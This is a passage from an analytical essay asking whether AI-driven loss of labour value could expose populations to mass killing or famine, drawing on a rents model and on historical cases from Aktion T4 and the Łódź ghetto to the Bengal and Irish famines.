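The link between oil and mass killing is plausible but not well established, because other studies of resources and mass killing have mixed results. According to Hoeffler's survey, Querido finds that African governments were more likely to attack civilians in countries with oil or with diamonds in river gravel, and that more civilians died in countries that produced both. Besançon finds some evidence that resource income raises the risk of genocide. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol find no significant relationship for 1960 to 1999, which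 is most of the period that Esteban and colleagues study.

### Unneeded, or in the way?

Even if the link is real, it has two quite different possible explanations. Rulers with oil might kill more because they can do without people's labour and taxes, or they might kill people who live on top of the oil.

The data on ethnic groups point towards the second explanation. Hoeffler reports that Esteban and colleagues found that groups were at greater risk if their home region produced oil or diamonds, or had good soil. A group on fertile land has something valuable, which others want and could farm themselves. Rohner points out that minorities in oil regions also have a reason to secede, with examples from Aceh in Indonesia to South Sudan. Governments may be responding to that threat.

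Hoeffler also objects to the idea that groups are killed for their wealth. Rebels commit much of the violence against civilians, but they seldom control oil fields, because extracting oil usually takes foreign companies that work with governments. This objection applies less to the largest massacres. Esteban and colleagues cite evidence that rebels mostly kill on a small scale and that governments carry out nearly all mass killings.

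Research on rebel groups and their sponsors gives better evidence that dependence protects people. An armed group that needs villagers for food, shelter and information has an incentive to treat them tolerably. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood, whose work Hoeffler summarises, find that money from a foreign state greatly weakens this incentive. They also find that rebels are less violent when the sponsor is a democracy, perhaps because human rights groups there put pressure on it, and more violent when there are several sponsors, since no single one can restrain them. However, Wood finds in a separate study that income from gemstones or drugs had no effect on rebels' violence against civilians. Diamond money should make rebels as independent of civilians as foreign money does, so independence doesn't seem to fully explain the violence.

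The argument from dependence has somewhat firmer support when applied to abuses short of killing. *A political economy of human rights* argues that a state loses less by repressing its citizens if it does not rely on them for revenue. In the study's cross-national data, states that relied on oil violated people's physical security more, across several measures of oil income and of abuse.

Governments can also use resource income to keep the peace. In *Rentier peace or resource curse?*, Basedau and Lay contrast the claim that oil encourages civil war with the theory of the rentier state, a state that lives on resource income. They think research on war has neglected this theory. Rohner agrees that some Gulf monarchies seem to have used oil money to calm discontent during the Arab Spring, but sees no compelling large-scale evidence that valuable resources reduce conflict. Rohner puts more weight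 on institutions, and cites Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done well because their institutions are strong.

### Replacing oil with AI

Esteban and colleagues do not discuss AI, so applying their model to it is an extension of their work. The natural way to apply it is to treat the output of AI systems as R, because that output does not depend on how many people there are, and falling wages as a fall in β, the amount a person adds to output.

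AI could raise β before lowering it. While AI systems mainly help people work faster, each person produces more, so killing becomes more wasteful. If output per person doubled from 1 to 2 in the example, the threshold would rise from 54.5 to 106.5. If AI systems later replaced people instead of assisting them, β would fall. As it approached zero, the threshold would fall toward 2.5, and almost any AI income would be enough to end the peace.

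That conclusion depends on group i having a 40% chance of winning a war, which follows from the model's assumption that a group's strength is proportional to its size. AI might well break this assumption. If machines did the policing and fighting, a large population could be nearly powerless against a small group that controlled the machines. People who cannot win a rebellion cannot demand anything, so rulers don't have to share with them and gain nothing by killing them.

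In the example, with β at 0.1 and rents at 30, peace returns if group i's chance of winning drops below about 12%. If β is 0.01 instead, the chance has to drop below about 1.4%. So in the model a population is in most danger of deliberate killing when its labour has lost its value but it can still fight back. This would happen if AI replaced workers well before it replaced soldiers, which seems the more likely order because armies still consist mostly of people. People would still have some leverage during this period, and a bargain that they could enforce by other means might hold.

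Peace in this sense guarantees people very little. In the model, a group that receives nothing has an income of zero, but real people with no income starve unless they have land or can trade with each other.

Keeping them alive might therefore cost the rulers some amount c per person, covering food, housing, energy and perhaps policing. Each person is then worth β − c to the rulers, who gain from getting rid of people once c is greater than β. They could do this by killing people or by abandoning them, which takes less organisation. But rulers bear this cost only if they provide for people, or want the land, water or energy that people use. A population that could feed itself on land nobody else wanted would cost them almost nothing.

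Payoffs in the model are linear, so an extra unit of income is worth the same to a ruler who has 30 as to one who has 3,000. Suppose 40 people each cost 0.3 to support and produce 0.1. Killing them saves 8, which is over a quarter of an AI income of 30 but less than 0.3% of an AI income of 3,000. In the model, both savings give the ruler the same incentive to kill. But a real ruler with the larger income would barely notice the money, and even a mild reluctance to kill or a small risk of punishment would probably outweigh the gain.

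This objection is weaker when the motive for killing is to avoid sharing power. A group with a 40% chance of winning a war can demand roughly 40% of the income, however large the income becomes, and giving up that much may hurt even a very rich ruler. But as incomes grow, the group's members would also have less reason to risk their lives for more, and once comfortable they might settle for much less than 40%.

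Competition between states could make the linear assumption more realistic, because a ruler in an arms race may want every extra unit of output. But a saving of 0.3% would hardly affect the race.

The model also leaves out how the ruling group treats its own members, and assumes that belonging to the ruling ethnic group or party protects them. In the example, 60 people rule together and their interests never diverge. But if machines did the work and the fighting, most of those 60 would be as redundant as the 40 they rule, and a leader who controlled the machines would have the same financial reason to stop sharing with them.

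## Did being useful protect people? The historical record

If people's labour protects them, we would expect rulers to have mostly spared the people they could use, and to have treated a group better when they began to need its work and worse when they no longer needed it. The most informative cases are those in which rulers killed people whose work they needed, because a list of useful people who survived would prove little.

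### Land or labour

Patrick Wolfe, an Australian historian of colonialism, argued that colonisers treated people according to what they wanted from them. Settlers in Australia and North America wanted land, so they set out to remove the people who lived on it. Planters wanted labour, so they enslaved Africans. Wolfe thought this difference explained American rules about race. The children of enslaved women were slaves, and anyone with a known African ancestor counted as black, so slave owners gained property with every birth. Indigenous people with European ancestors counted as less Indigenous, which left fewer people with a claim to land. Wolfe called the settlers' aim "elimination", by which he meant expulsion and the removal of children to white families as well as killing.

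Tasmania is a clear case of colonists wanting land but not needing the labor of the people who lived on it. The British arrived in 1803, turned hunting grounds into sheep pasture, and had convicts to do the work. Years of killing, disease and hunger left only about 200 of several thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians alive by the mid-1830s. But the colonists also saw them as a threat. Madley (2004) describes a pattern of frontier genocide in which invasion ruins the Indigenous economy, and Indigenous people then attack settlers and their property to regain what they have lost. In Tasmania, the governor responded to such attacks with martial law.

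The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, even though Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. Owners had a financial reason to keep alive people who were expensive to replace. On the Caribbean sugar islands, where planters could buy replacements from slave ships for much longer, deaths generally outnumbered births. Tropical disease and the work itself explain part of this, but planters probably also took less care of people they could easily replace.

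Wolfe's critics think the division is too neat. The historian Robin Kelley objects in Verso Books' *Forum on Patrick Wolfe* that settlers in Africa wanted both land and labour. Englert (2020) argues in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* that settler colonies have both eliminated and exploited Indigenous people, sometimes switching from one to the other. The history of German South West Africa supports both objections. From 1904 the German army killed tens of thousands of Herero, although the governor had argued that the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. The army then forced the survivors to work.

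Wolfe's contrast also cannot show whether being unneeded is dangerous by itself. The colonists had no use for Aboriginal Tasmanians but wanted their land, so either fact could explain the killing.

### Killing people as a burden

The Nazi murder of disabled people is a better test of the two explanations, because the victims could not have threatened the state and held no territory it wanted. Around 1938, the Nazi Party's racial office advertised its magazine with a poster that put the lifetime cost of a disabled man at 60,000 Reichsmarks and reminded readers that this was their money too. Military Wiki's *Action T4* reproduces the wording.

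In October 1939 Hitler signed an authorisation to kill such patients and dated it 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. Under the programme later called Aktion T4, doctors killed 70,273 people by August 1941, when Hitler halted the official programme after public protests. Staff in children's wards killed at least 10,000 more by overdose or starvation, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*. The killings continued less openly until 1945. The museum's *The Murder of the Handicapped* estimates the total at 250,000.

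German officials chose the victims largely by how productive they were, as History on the Net notes, and called them "useless eaters". This is probably the closest historical parallel to the fear that rulers will kill people who have become an economic burden. But every industrial country had patients who could not work, and most had eugenicists who thought such people should not have children. The United States and Sweden sterilised tens of thousands of people under eugenic laws but did not go on to kill them. Mass murder of people because they were economically redundant was very rare, and in Germany it took a dictatorship, a war, and an ideology that already treated these people as a biological danger.

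### Starving prisoners in a labour shortage

In spring 1941 Herbert Backe, a senior official in the German food ministry, worked out on Hitler's instructions how to feed the army from Soviet territory during the coming invasion. The officials involved expected tens of millions of people there to starve. Historians call this the Hunger Plan, but they disagree about how far it guided the army's actions, as *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* explains.

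The 2026 forum post on AI argues that states would kill people to free up the resources those people consume, and the nearest precedent for this is the Hunger Plan. Germany failed to carry it out in full. The historian Adam Tooze says in *The Nazi killing mentality* that starving 30 to 40 million people was unrealistic with so few German forces behind the lines. It was much easier to starve people who were already behind barbed wire. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the German occupiers starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens between 1941 and 1944, a large share of them prisoners of war.

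The deaths of Soviet prisoners are hard to reconcile with the idea that labour protects people, because Germany badly needed workers. According to Rolf Keller in *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (Hayes, Allen and colleagues, 2004), labour officials expected at least 800,000 vacancies by the end of 1941, even if Germany won quickly. But Hitler did not want Communists inside Germany and at first forbade almost all use of Soviet prisoners there. Military leaders assumed that a quick victory would soon send German soldiers back to their farms and factories, and they also regarded the prisoners as "useless eaters".

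Some Soviet prisoners worked anyway, but they were fed so little that they could hardly do anything. On one marsh-draining project, they did 10–20% as much work as the French prisoners before them, and a local official photographed them eating grass. Employers complained that Soviet prisoners cost the same as French ones and were not worth the money.

On 31 October 1941, with the quick victory not achieved, Hitler ordered the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners as workers and accepted that they would need adequate food. Rations for workers had already gone up, but prisoners too weak to work now got less, which Keller calls essentially a death sentence. The change came too late for most prisoners. The number at work in Germany fell from 225,000 in November to 150,000 in February 1942, and by the spring about two million of the 3.4 million prisoners captured in 1941 were dead. The usual estimate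 for the whole war is 3.3 million deaths among 5.7 million prisoners.

The need for labour did change policy, but only after Germany's leaders noticed it. Werner Mansfeld, who was in charge of allocating workers, wrote in February 1942 that the difficulties would not have arisen if the decision had come in time. Rulers could make a similar mistake during an AI transition by giving up on people because they expect machines to replace them soon.

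French, British and American prisoners in Germany fared much better, and their labour value does not explain why. Germany largely applied the Geneva Convention to them, but it did not reply to a Soviet offer to respect the convention's principles if Germany did the same. The French prisoners were highly productive partly because they were treated better and had enough to eat.

### Jewish workers

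The Nazi state drove German Jews out of their jobs and businesses before it forced them to work. Wolf Gruner, also writing in Hayes and colleagues' collection, describes how this left many needing public support. Officials feared unrest and did not want to support people who gave nothing in return, so from December 1938 labour offices conscripted unemployed Jews, mostly for heavy manual work at first. By the summer of 1941, almost 60,000 were doing forced labour in Germany and Austria.

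By that autumn Germany also had two million foreign forced labourers. Next to them, 60,000 Jews seemed insignificant to Nazi leaders, who saw no economic reason to delay the deportations. Berlin's war industries got deportation postponed for many of their Jewish workers, but the Gestapo removed those workers from the factories in February 1943.

The best evidence that usefulness could save lives comes from Starachowice, a Polish town where Jewish prisoners worked in a steel mill and a munitions plant. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed what happened there from the accounts of 175 survivors. The factories rented the prisoners from the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, for four or five złoty a day. During typhus epidemics the managers had sick prisoners shot, because they cost as much to rent as healthy ones and the factories could replace them.

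By May 1943 the Germans had killed almost all the Jews in the district except those in hiding or in work camps, so the managers could no longer replace the prisoners they shot. They sent the commandant away and announced that nobody would shoot the sick any more, presumably because of this shortage of workers and not because their ideology had changed.

But being useful helped only if the people who benefited could stop the people who wanted to kill, and the managers did not have the final say. That November the SS took away and shot about 150 prisoners from the camp, apparently under a policy for the whole district. Before the camps opened, Jews in the town had bribed German officials, hoping to give them a stake in keeping the community alive. Browning thinks they judged the Germans' greed correctly but overestimated the local officials' power. The police chief took their money but had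 no influence over Nazi policy.

Łódź was a much larger test. The Germans sealed its ghetto so thoroughly that residents could smuggle in little food and had to work in exchange for what the Germans delivered. Chaim Rumkowski, the ghetto's German-appointed leader, adopted a strategy of "rescue through labour". By July 1942 the ghetto had 74 workshops, and about 90% of what they made went to the army, according to the Holocaust Historical Society's *Łódź (Litzmannstadt)*.

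In one sense the strategy worked, because Łódź outlasted every other ghetto in German-occupied Poland. But it also meant deporting the people the Germans considered unproductive, including children, the old and the sick, according to the Melbourne Holocaust Museum's *Lodz Ghetto*. The Taube Center's *End of the Łódź Ghetto* records that more than 200,000 Jews passed through the ghetto and over 45,000 died there. About 75,000 were left in the spring of 1944. By the end of August the Germans had deported all but about 1,500 to Chełmno and Auschwitz and murdered most of those deported. The Red Army reached the city less than five months later. If it had come sooner, historians might now describe Rumkowski's strategy as a terrible bargain that saved tens of thousands of people.

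Work protected Jews in the Lublin district for less time. In 1943 Jews rose up in the Warsaw and Białystok ghettos and at the Treblinka and Sobibor killing centres. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, feared more revolts and ordered the murder of the district's remaining Jewish forced labourers. Many of them were experienced textile workers who sewed uniforms for the army. Starting on 3 November, SS and police units, including Reserve Police Battalion 101, shot more than 42,000 people. The workers had become more valuable because Germany was losing the war and was short of labour, but the regime gave more weight to the greater danger it now saw in them.

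### Were the victims "surplus population"?

The historians Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argued in 1991 that economic planning was the main motive for the Holocaust. Their book *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (published in English as *Architects of Annihilation*) describes economists and demographers who worked for the German occupation and believed that Poland had too many people living on small, unproductive farms. These planners expected more efficient farming to put many peasants out of work. Some peasants could move into trade and crafts, but Jews owned a large share of the small businesses. The planners reasoned that removing the Jews would make room for the peasants and also reduce the population. On this account, racism mainly explains why the Germans began with the Jews. Aly and Heim thought the Hunger Plan and the starving of prisoners were part of the same project.

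Noakes (2004), reviewing the translation, accepts that many such planners existed and that they helped to make extermination seem reasonable. But Aly and Heim do not show that the planners decisively influenced the men who ordered the killing. Overpopulation in Poland also does not explain why Germany, in the middle of a war, used scarce trains to collect Jews from all over Europe. The Independent's review of *Architects of Annihilation* gives the example of Rhodes, where deporting the Jews made no economic sense. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states, asked Berlin whether to kill Jews regardless of their usefulness to the economy. Berlin replied that economic considerations were "fundamentally irrelevant".

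Browning also replied to Aly and Heim that many of the Germans who ran the ghettos had wanted to make them productive, and had made some progress when orders to kill the inhabitants overrode their efforts. If German policy had followed economic reasoning, more of the workers would have lived.

*Population, Economics and Genocide* (Housden, 1995) compares the treatment of Jews and non-Jewish Poles through the diaries of Hans Frank, who governed much of occupied Poland. In December 1942 food was so short that two million Poles faced losing their official rations. Frank recorded that some officials wanted to exterminate all the Poles, while others wanted to keep only those who could work. The regime did neither. It needed quiet and reasonably healthy workers, so Frank held back 200,000 tonnes of grain that Germany expected to receive and decided to raise Polish workers' rations from September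 1943. But he also said that the land would become German once the war was won and that the Poles would not stay.

In the same year, the same government finished killing nearly all the Jews under its control, including tens of thousands who were working for it. According to Housden, the worsening war meant death for Jews but life for Poles. The value of the Poles' labour probably mattered a great deal to their survival, since the regime had no urgent wish to kill them. It doesn't fully explain their survival, however, because Frank had always given them a somewhat higher status than Jews.

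The critics seem to have the stronger case on the murder of the Jews. Aly and Heim's account better fits disabled patients and Soviet prisoners, whom officials openly described as not worth feeding. But the regime often created the "surplus" itself. It impoverished German Jews, then complained of the cost of supporting them. In Poland it expelled people to make room for ethnic German settlers, then treated the resulting overcrowding as a problem.

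### Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, the Communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, emptied the towns and made almost everyone work on collective farms or building projects. It emptied the towns partly for security, because it had too few people to control them. It called the former townspeople "New People" and told them, "To keep you is no benefit. To destroy you is no loss."

This was false as a statement about the economy. The regime had hardly any machinery and its plans depended on growing much more rice, so it lost labour it needed with each death. Yet about 1.5 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, died from execution, starvation and overwork, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Khmer Rouge*, which gives a range of 850,000 to two million. Cadres often killed people who were too sick to work, treating illness as laziness or sabotage.

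A ruler can depend on workers in general without depending on any particular worker. If a village has a thousand labourers, losing one makes almost no difference to the harvest, so an official who suspects a labourer of disloyalty has little economic reason to spare them. The losses become serious only when many officials reason this way. Workers can overcome this weakness by acting together, for instance in a strike, but the Khmer Rouge made that nearly impossible.

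### What Arendt and Rubenstein meant by superfluous people

Two well-known writers described the victims of mass murder as superfluous, but they meant different things by the word. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt used it for people who had lost their place in any political community, such as refugees without citizenship. What happened to them no longer depended on anything they did or said. Being superfluous in this sense is mainly a political condition, so even someone who works very hard can be superfluous. *Hannah Arendt, Totalitarianism, and the Social Sciences* adds that, in Arendt's view, terror was partly meant to make people accept that they were expendable.

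The American theologian Richard Rubenstein gave the idea a more economic meaning in *The Cunning of History* (1975) and *The Age of Triage* (1983). He defined a surplus population as one that could find no viable role in its society. He thought modernisation kept producing such populations and that governments were tempted to get rid of them.

Rubenstein's meaning is closer to the worry about AI, but Arendt's fits the cases better. The workers in Łódź had no rights, and most of them died despite their economic role. Disabled people in Sweden often had rights even without an economic role, and they were not murdered.

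### People whom states support without needing them

Most people who are of no economic use to their governments are in no danger from them. Rich democracies spend an average of about 8% of GDP on public pensions, and nearly 30% of Japan's population is 65 or older. Many governments also pay unemployed people for long periods and provide expensive care for people who will never work.

Many states look after people with severe disabilities from birth, even though nobody owes them anything for past work or expects them to work in future. This is better evidence that states protect people who aren't useful than state support for pensioners or unemployed people. Pensioners used to work, they vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to receive one later, while unemployed people may be useful again next year.

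But all of these people live among others who work. Their relatives pay taxes, serve in the army and would be angry if the government let them die. The record therefore shows that an individual or a minority can be safe without being useful, but it cannot show that a whole population would be. Even the oil monarchies need people to police and defend them.

Usefulness has been neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It made the most difference where rulers were indifferent to a group and replacements were hard to find, as with the Poles in 1943. Where rulers saw the group as a mortal enemy, usefulness usually only delayed the killing. It also protected people only while they could work, so it did nothing for workers' children or for anyone who fell ill, and those it protected could still be enslaved.

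AI would threaten this kind of protection by making people easy to replace. The managers in Starachowice stopped shooting sick prisoners when they ran out of replacements, and Nazi leaders stopped worrying about losing 60,000 Jewish workers once they had two million foreign workers. If AI systems could do most jobs cheaply, nearly everyone would be as easy to replace as those 60,000 workers, and would have to rely on protections that do not depend on work.

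## Famine: death when labour no longer buys food

Most people can eat because someone pays them or a relative to work. If the pay stopped, they could starve without anyone intending it. Many victims of past famines were people whose work suddenly bought much less food.

### How people starve when there is food

Starvation means that some people do not have enough to eat, which is different from a shortage of food. The economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) builds a theory of famine on this distinction. People can sell what they own, including their ability to work. They can also use it to produce something, or claim benefits the state owes them. Sen calls the full range of goods a person could legally obtain in these ways an exchange entitlement. People face starvation when no combination of goods in that range includes enough food.

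For someone who lives by selling one thing, the calculation is simple:

food obtainable = amount sold × its price ÷ the price of food

Suppose a labourer earns 100 a week, grain costs 5 a kilo, and the labourer's family needs 14 kilos a week.

| | Weekly wage | Price of a kilo | Kilos the wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Wage halves | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Grain price doubles | 100 | 10 | 10 |
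| Both | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Either change alone leaves the family short of food, and together they cut its food to a quarter. The family now needs 140 a week for grain and earns 50, so savings of 900 would last ten weeks. A neighbour who receives 20 kilos of grain a week instead of money loses nothing. The country's harvest could stay the same size throughout.

### Bengal, 1943

The famine of 1943–44 in Bengal, then a province of British India, killed between two and three million people. Japan had conquered Burma and cut off its rice exports. A cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the winter crop, and the government was printing money to pay for the war. In one district that Sen studied, a farm labourer's daily wage rose 35% between December 1941 and May 1943, but the price of rice rose more than fivefold. A day's work then bought about a quarter as much rice as before, almost the same fall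 as in the example.

Deaths depended heavily on occupation. Sen cites a survey of five villages in Faridpur district that recorded how many families became destitute in 1943 and how many were "wiped off".

| Occupation | Became destitute | "Wiped off" |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural labourers | 52% | 40% |
| Artisans | 35% | 10% |
| Peasant farmers and share-croppers | 18% | 6% |
| All families | 29% | 15% |

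Five villages are a small sample, but a survey of 386 villages found a similar pattern. Farm labourers became destitute more than three times as often as peasants and share-croppers, who had rice of their own. Fishermen did worst, partly because the army had confiscated boats to keep the Japanese from getting them.

Calcutta's workers mostly escaped the Bengal famine of 1943. The government and employers guaranteed food to more than a million of them and their dependants, because the city's factories supplied the war. Starving people from the countryside died in front of well-stocked shops that the state protected. Bengal needed farm labourers too, but it had so many that it produced the largest rice crop in its history that year even as huge numbers of them died.

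Scholars still argue about whether Bengal was short of food before that crop came in. Sen calculates that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Allowing for wheat imports and population growth, he finds about 9% more food per person than in 1941, when there was no famine.

The historian Mark Tauger objected in 2011 that these figures came mainly from crop forecasts, which missed the damage from an exceptionally virulent fungus. Sen replied that he had used corrected figures, and that the measurements of fungus damage came from research stations in only two of Bengal's 27 districts. The dispute has continued since, and Bowbrick (2026), in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi's Paper*, rejects the suggestion that it is merely about words.

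In History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda concludes from indirect evidence that Bengal had a real shortage of rice, though nobody can say how large. If there had been enough rice, somebody must have been hoarding it, but officials who searched for hoards in the summer of 1943 found little. When the new harvest came in, prices fell less than they would have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks. Smallholders also sold land in enormous numbers, which suggests that even many people who grew rice did not have enough.

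That seems the most likely answer, and it makes Bengal a weaker example of famine amid plenty than Sen believed. But Sen's theory still explains who died. A shortage of a few per cent, or even 20%, does not by itself explain why 40% of labourers' families were wiped out, compared with 6% of farmers' families in the same villages.

Britain could also have sent food. Ó Gráda's *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* (2010) describes how the war cabinet responded to pleas for grain in July 1943 by offering 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and a "token" shipment of up to 50,000 tons of wheat, which was to wait in Ceylon for instructions. In September it refused to divert more ships. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right, at least as far as the war was concerned, that starving "under-fed Bengalis" mattered less than starving "sturdy Greeks",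 but Amery thought this ignored Britain's responsibility to its empire. The cabinet gave Bengalis' survival a low priority, though it did not set out to kill them.

### Ireland, 1845–52

About a million people died in Ireland after a blight destroyed most of the potato crop, and at least another million emigrated. Many farm labourers had received a patch of potato ground as their main wage, so they lost their food and their pay at once.

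Food exports are the most famous grievance about the Irish famine. Sen quotes the historian Cecil Woodham-Smith, who called it indisputable that "huge quantities of food" left for England while people starved. Sen does not find this surprising, since food in a market goes to people who can pay. Economic historians have replied that exports were small compared with the loss of potatoes, and that by 1847 Ireland was importing several times as much grain as it exported. Keeping the grain in Ireland would probably have helped most in the winter of 1846–47, before the imports arrived, but it could not have replaced the lost potatoes.

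Relief policy mattered more. The government first bought American maize, then hired the poor for public works. These employed about 700,000 people at their peak but often paid too little to buy food at famine prices. In the summer of 1847, soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. They were cheap and effective, but the government closed them that autumn and made Irish property owners pay for relief through local taxes.

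This gave landlords a reason to get rid of the poor. Landlords owed the whole tax on their smallest tenants' holdings, so each destitute family cost them money while paying little or no rent. They were in much the same position as the rulers in the formal model when keeping people alive costs more than those people produce. Another rule denied relief to anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre, which pushed families to give up their land to eat. Police recorded the permanent eviction of nearly 250,000 people between 1849 and 1854.

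Some Irish nationalists have called the famine genocide. Most historians reject this because there is no good evidence that the government intended to destroy the Irish, and because it fed more than a third of them for one summer. Many of the same historians blame ministers for caring more about public spending and free markets than about saving lives. The famine is one of the clearest cases of death by neglect, under the government of perhaps the richest country in the world. The British Treasury spent about £8 million on relief, part of it as loans, while in the 1830s the government had committed £20 million to compensate slave owners for freeing their slaves.

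### Do democracies prevent famine?

Sen later argued that famines do not occur in working democracies with a free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and politicians who ignore it expect to lose office. The main example is India, which had repeated famines under British rule but no comparable disaster since independence. Ó Gráda summarises studies of Indian states, which find that governments provided more disaster relief where more people read newspapers and where politicians were more accountable to voters.

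Bengal and Ireland fit the claim reasonably well. Britain had a free press in the 1840s and Ireland elected members of Parliament, but hardly any of the Irish poor could vote. In Bengal, wartime censors kept the full effects of the 1942 cyclone out of the news until January 1943. The Calcutta *Statesman* repeated the government's account for months before it published the photographs that made the famine world news.

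Critics often cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. These are fairly weak counterexamples because the death tolls were low by historical standards. Ó Gráda's *The Ripple that Drowns?* (2007) uses southern Africa in 2002 and Niger in 2005 to show how aid, markets and public action now limit deaths after a crop failure.

Sudan is a stronger counterexample. It had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed as many as 250,000 people in the south by some estimates. That government was fighting southern rebels in a civil war and had given weapons to militias that raided southern villages. Sen's defenders can reply that Sudan was not a working democracy, but disqualifying every democracy that has a famine would make his claim true by definition. A narrower and more useful claim is that elections protect people whose votes or sympathisers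 can remove the government, but do much less for people the majority regards as an enemy.

Elections also seem to prevent sudden mass death better than slow harm. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, independent India avoided famine while showing "a hardy indifference to mass malnutrition".

### Famine as a political act

Alex de Waal, who has studied famine in Sudan and Ethiopia since the 1980s, argues in *Mass Starvation* (2017) that modern famines are mostly political acts. The world has enough food, transport and medicine to stop them, so when many people starve, it is usually because someone has used hunger as a weapon or blocked aid. De Waal points out that "starve" can also mean something people do to other people. Ó Gráda's *Making Famine History* (2007) supports part of this, finding that war and totalitarianism caused more famine deaths in the twentieth century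 than overpopulation and economic backwardness.

The current war in Sudan, which began in 2023, is a recent example. UN agencies, governments and aid groups grade hunger using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which runs from Phase 1 to Phase 5, or famine. An area normally reaches Phase 5 when at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food, about 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger and related disease. In August 2024 the IPC's review committee found famine in Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people near the city of El Fasher. In November 2025 the IPC classified El Fasher as in famine, after the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces had besieged the city for about 18 months.

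Nearly 19.5 million people, two in every five Sudanese, were in Phase 3 or worse in May 2026, according to WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). In October the IPC warned of a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan, and allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026) lists fighting, severe drought and a lack of aid money among the causes.

If de Waal is right, modern famines are weaker evidence about redundancy than they first seem. A siege needs soldiers to hold the roads, and the besiegers usually want the victims to surrender or leave. Starving a city this way is closer to deliberate killing like the Hunger Plan than to letting people die because their work has lost its value.

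### What people in a rich country would have to lose

Sen credited social security, rather than high average income, with keeping famine out of rich countries. With unemployment as high as it was in Britain and America around 1980, he wrote, there would have been widespread starvation, and possibly famine, without the minimum income that social security guaranteed each person. An AI transition could greatly raise average income while making far more people depend on that minimum.

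*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) presents a model in which human labour is no longer used in production once AI can do every task, and income from work falls to zero. People would then live on savings. Many households have only enough for a few weeks or months, though anyone with a lot of shares might become richer. Once savings ran out, nearly everyone without capital would need transfers, such as unemployment benefits, pensions or a basic income.

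Voters would have to lose their power before the transfers stopped. The hungry in Ireland and Bengal had little or no say in who governed them, but in an automated democracy the people without wages would be most of the electorate. A government that had to face them in a fair election could hardly let them starve. People would therefore probably lose their wages first, then their savings, then their political power, and finally their transfers. Many years could pass between the first loss and the last.

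Transfers could also fail without anyone cutting them. Bengal's labourers began to starve while earning more money than before, because prices had risen faster than their pay. A basic income set at a fixed sum of money would have the same weakness.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that advanced AI could make wages fall relative to the prices of housing, energy and food, because machines can replace labour but nobody can make more land. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages begin to fall at an earlier stage of automation if the supply of a resource such as land or minerals is fixed.

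Suppose someone receives 1,000 a month and spends 500 on rent, 150 on energy, 200 on food and 150 on everything else. If competition from data centres and their owners doubled rent and energy prices, the two would come to 1,300 a month. The person could not pay for both even after giving up food, although the price of food had not changed. In practice, people would share homes or move somewhere cheaper, and many would become homeless long before they starved.

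Sen calls the Bengal famine a "boom famine" because some people's rising incomes drove food prices beyond what others could pay. An AI economy that outbid people for land and energy would be a boom of this kind, and would resemble the economic side of what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* predicts a collapse in demand, because people without wages buy nothing. That would be closer to what Sen calls a slump famine, in which people cannot afford food even if it is cheap.

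All of this follows from the theory, but no one has observed it. Almost by definition, people with no income, savings, land or benefits will starve unless someone gives them food. Sen describes the approach as a general framework for analysing famines, and warns that the simple formula is "grossly misleading" for industrial economies, where people own many kinds of assets. The economic models show what would happen to wages under certain assumptions about technology, but not that a government would refuse to make up the shortfall.

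No country with modern social security is known to have had a famine in peacetime. But rich countries have let benefits fall behind the cost of living, and people have died earlier because of poverty. If a rich democracy neglected people it no longer needed, the first deaths would probably be similar, spread over many years, caused by cold, untreated illness and life on the streets, and much easier for voters to overlook than a famine.

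## Dehumanization and exclusionary ideology

Whether voters overlook such deaths depends partly on whether they think they owe the victims anything. In *Accounting for Genocide* (1979), the sociologist Helen Fein used the term "universe of obligation" for the people a society feels bound to protect. Members of the society demand redress when someone harms a person in this group, but they may not see harm to anyone else as wrong. Fein compared countries under German control and found that a larger share of Jews died where antisemitic movements had been strong before the war and where the SS faced fewer constraints.

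An exclusionary ideology pushes people out of this universe or keeps them out. It may describe them as less than human (which psychologists call dehumanization), as a threat, or as a burden. An AI transition would make it easy to call people without work a burden, but would not by itself make them look like vermin or traitors. So it matters which of these descriptions tends to come before killing.

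### Does dehumanization come first?

Gregory Stanton, the founder of Genocide Watch, developed the ten-stage model of genocide that many prevention groups use. He wrote the first version, which had eight stages, at the US State Department in 1996. The current stages are classification, symbolization, discrimination, dehumanization, organization, polarization, preparation, persecution, extermination and denial. Stanton says that several stages can happen at once.

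The usual objection is that Stanton drew the stages from known genocides, which don't show how often the same stages occur without genocide. Every society classifies people, many discriminate, and politicians in quite a few countries compare minorities to animals. If politicians did so in 40 countries and mass killing followed in only two, dehumanization would have preceded every mass killing, but a warning based on it would have been wrong in the other 38 countries.

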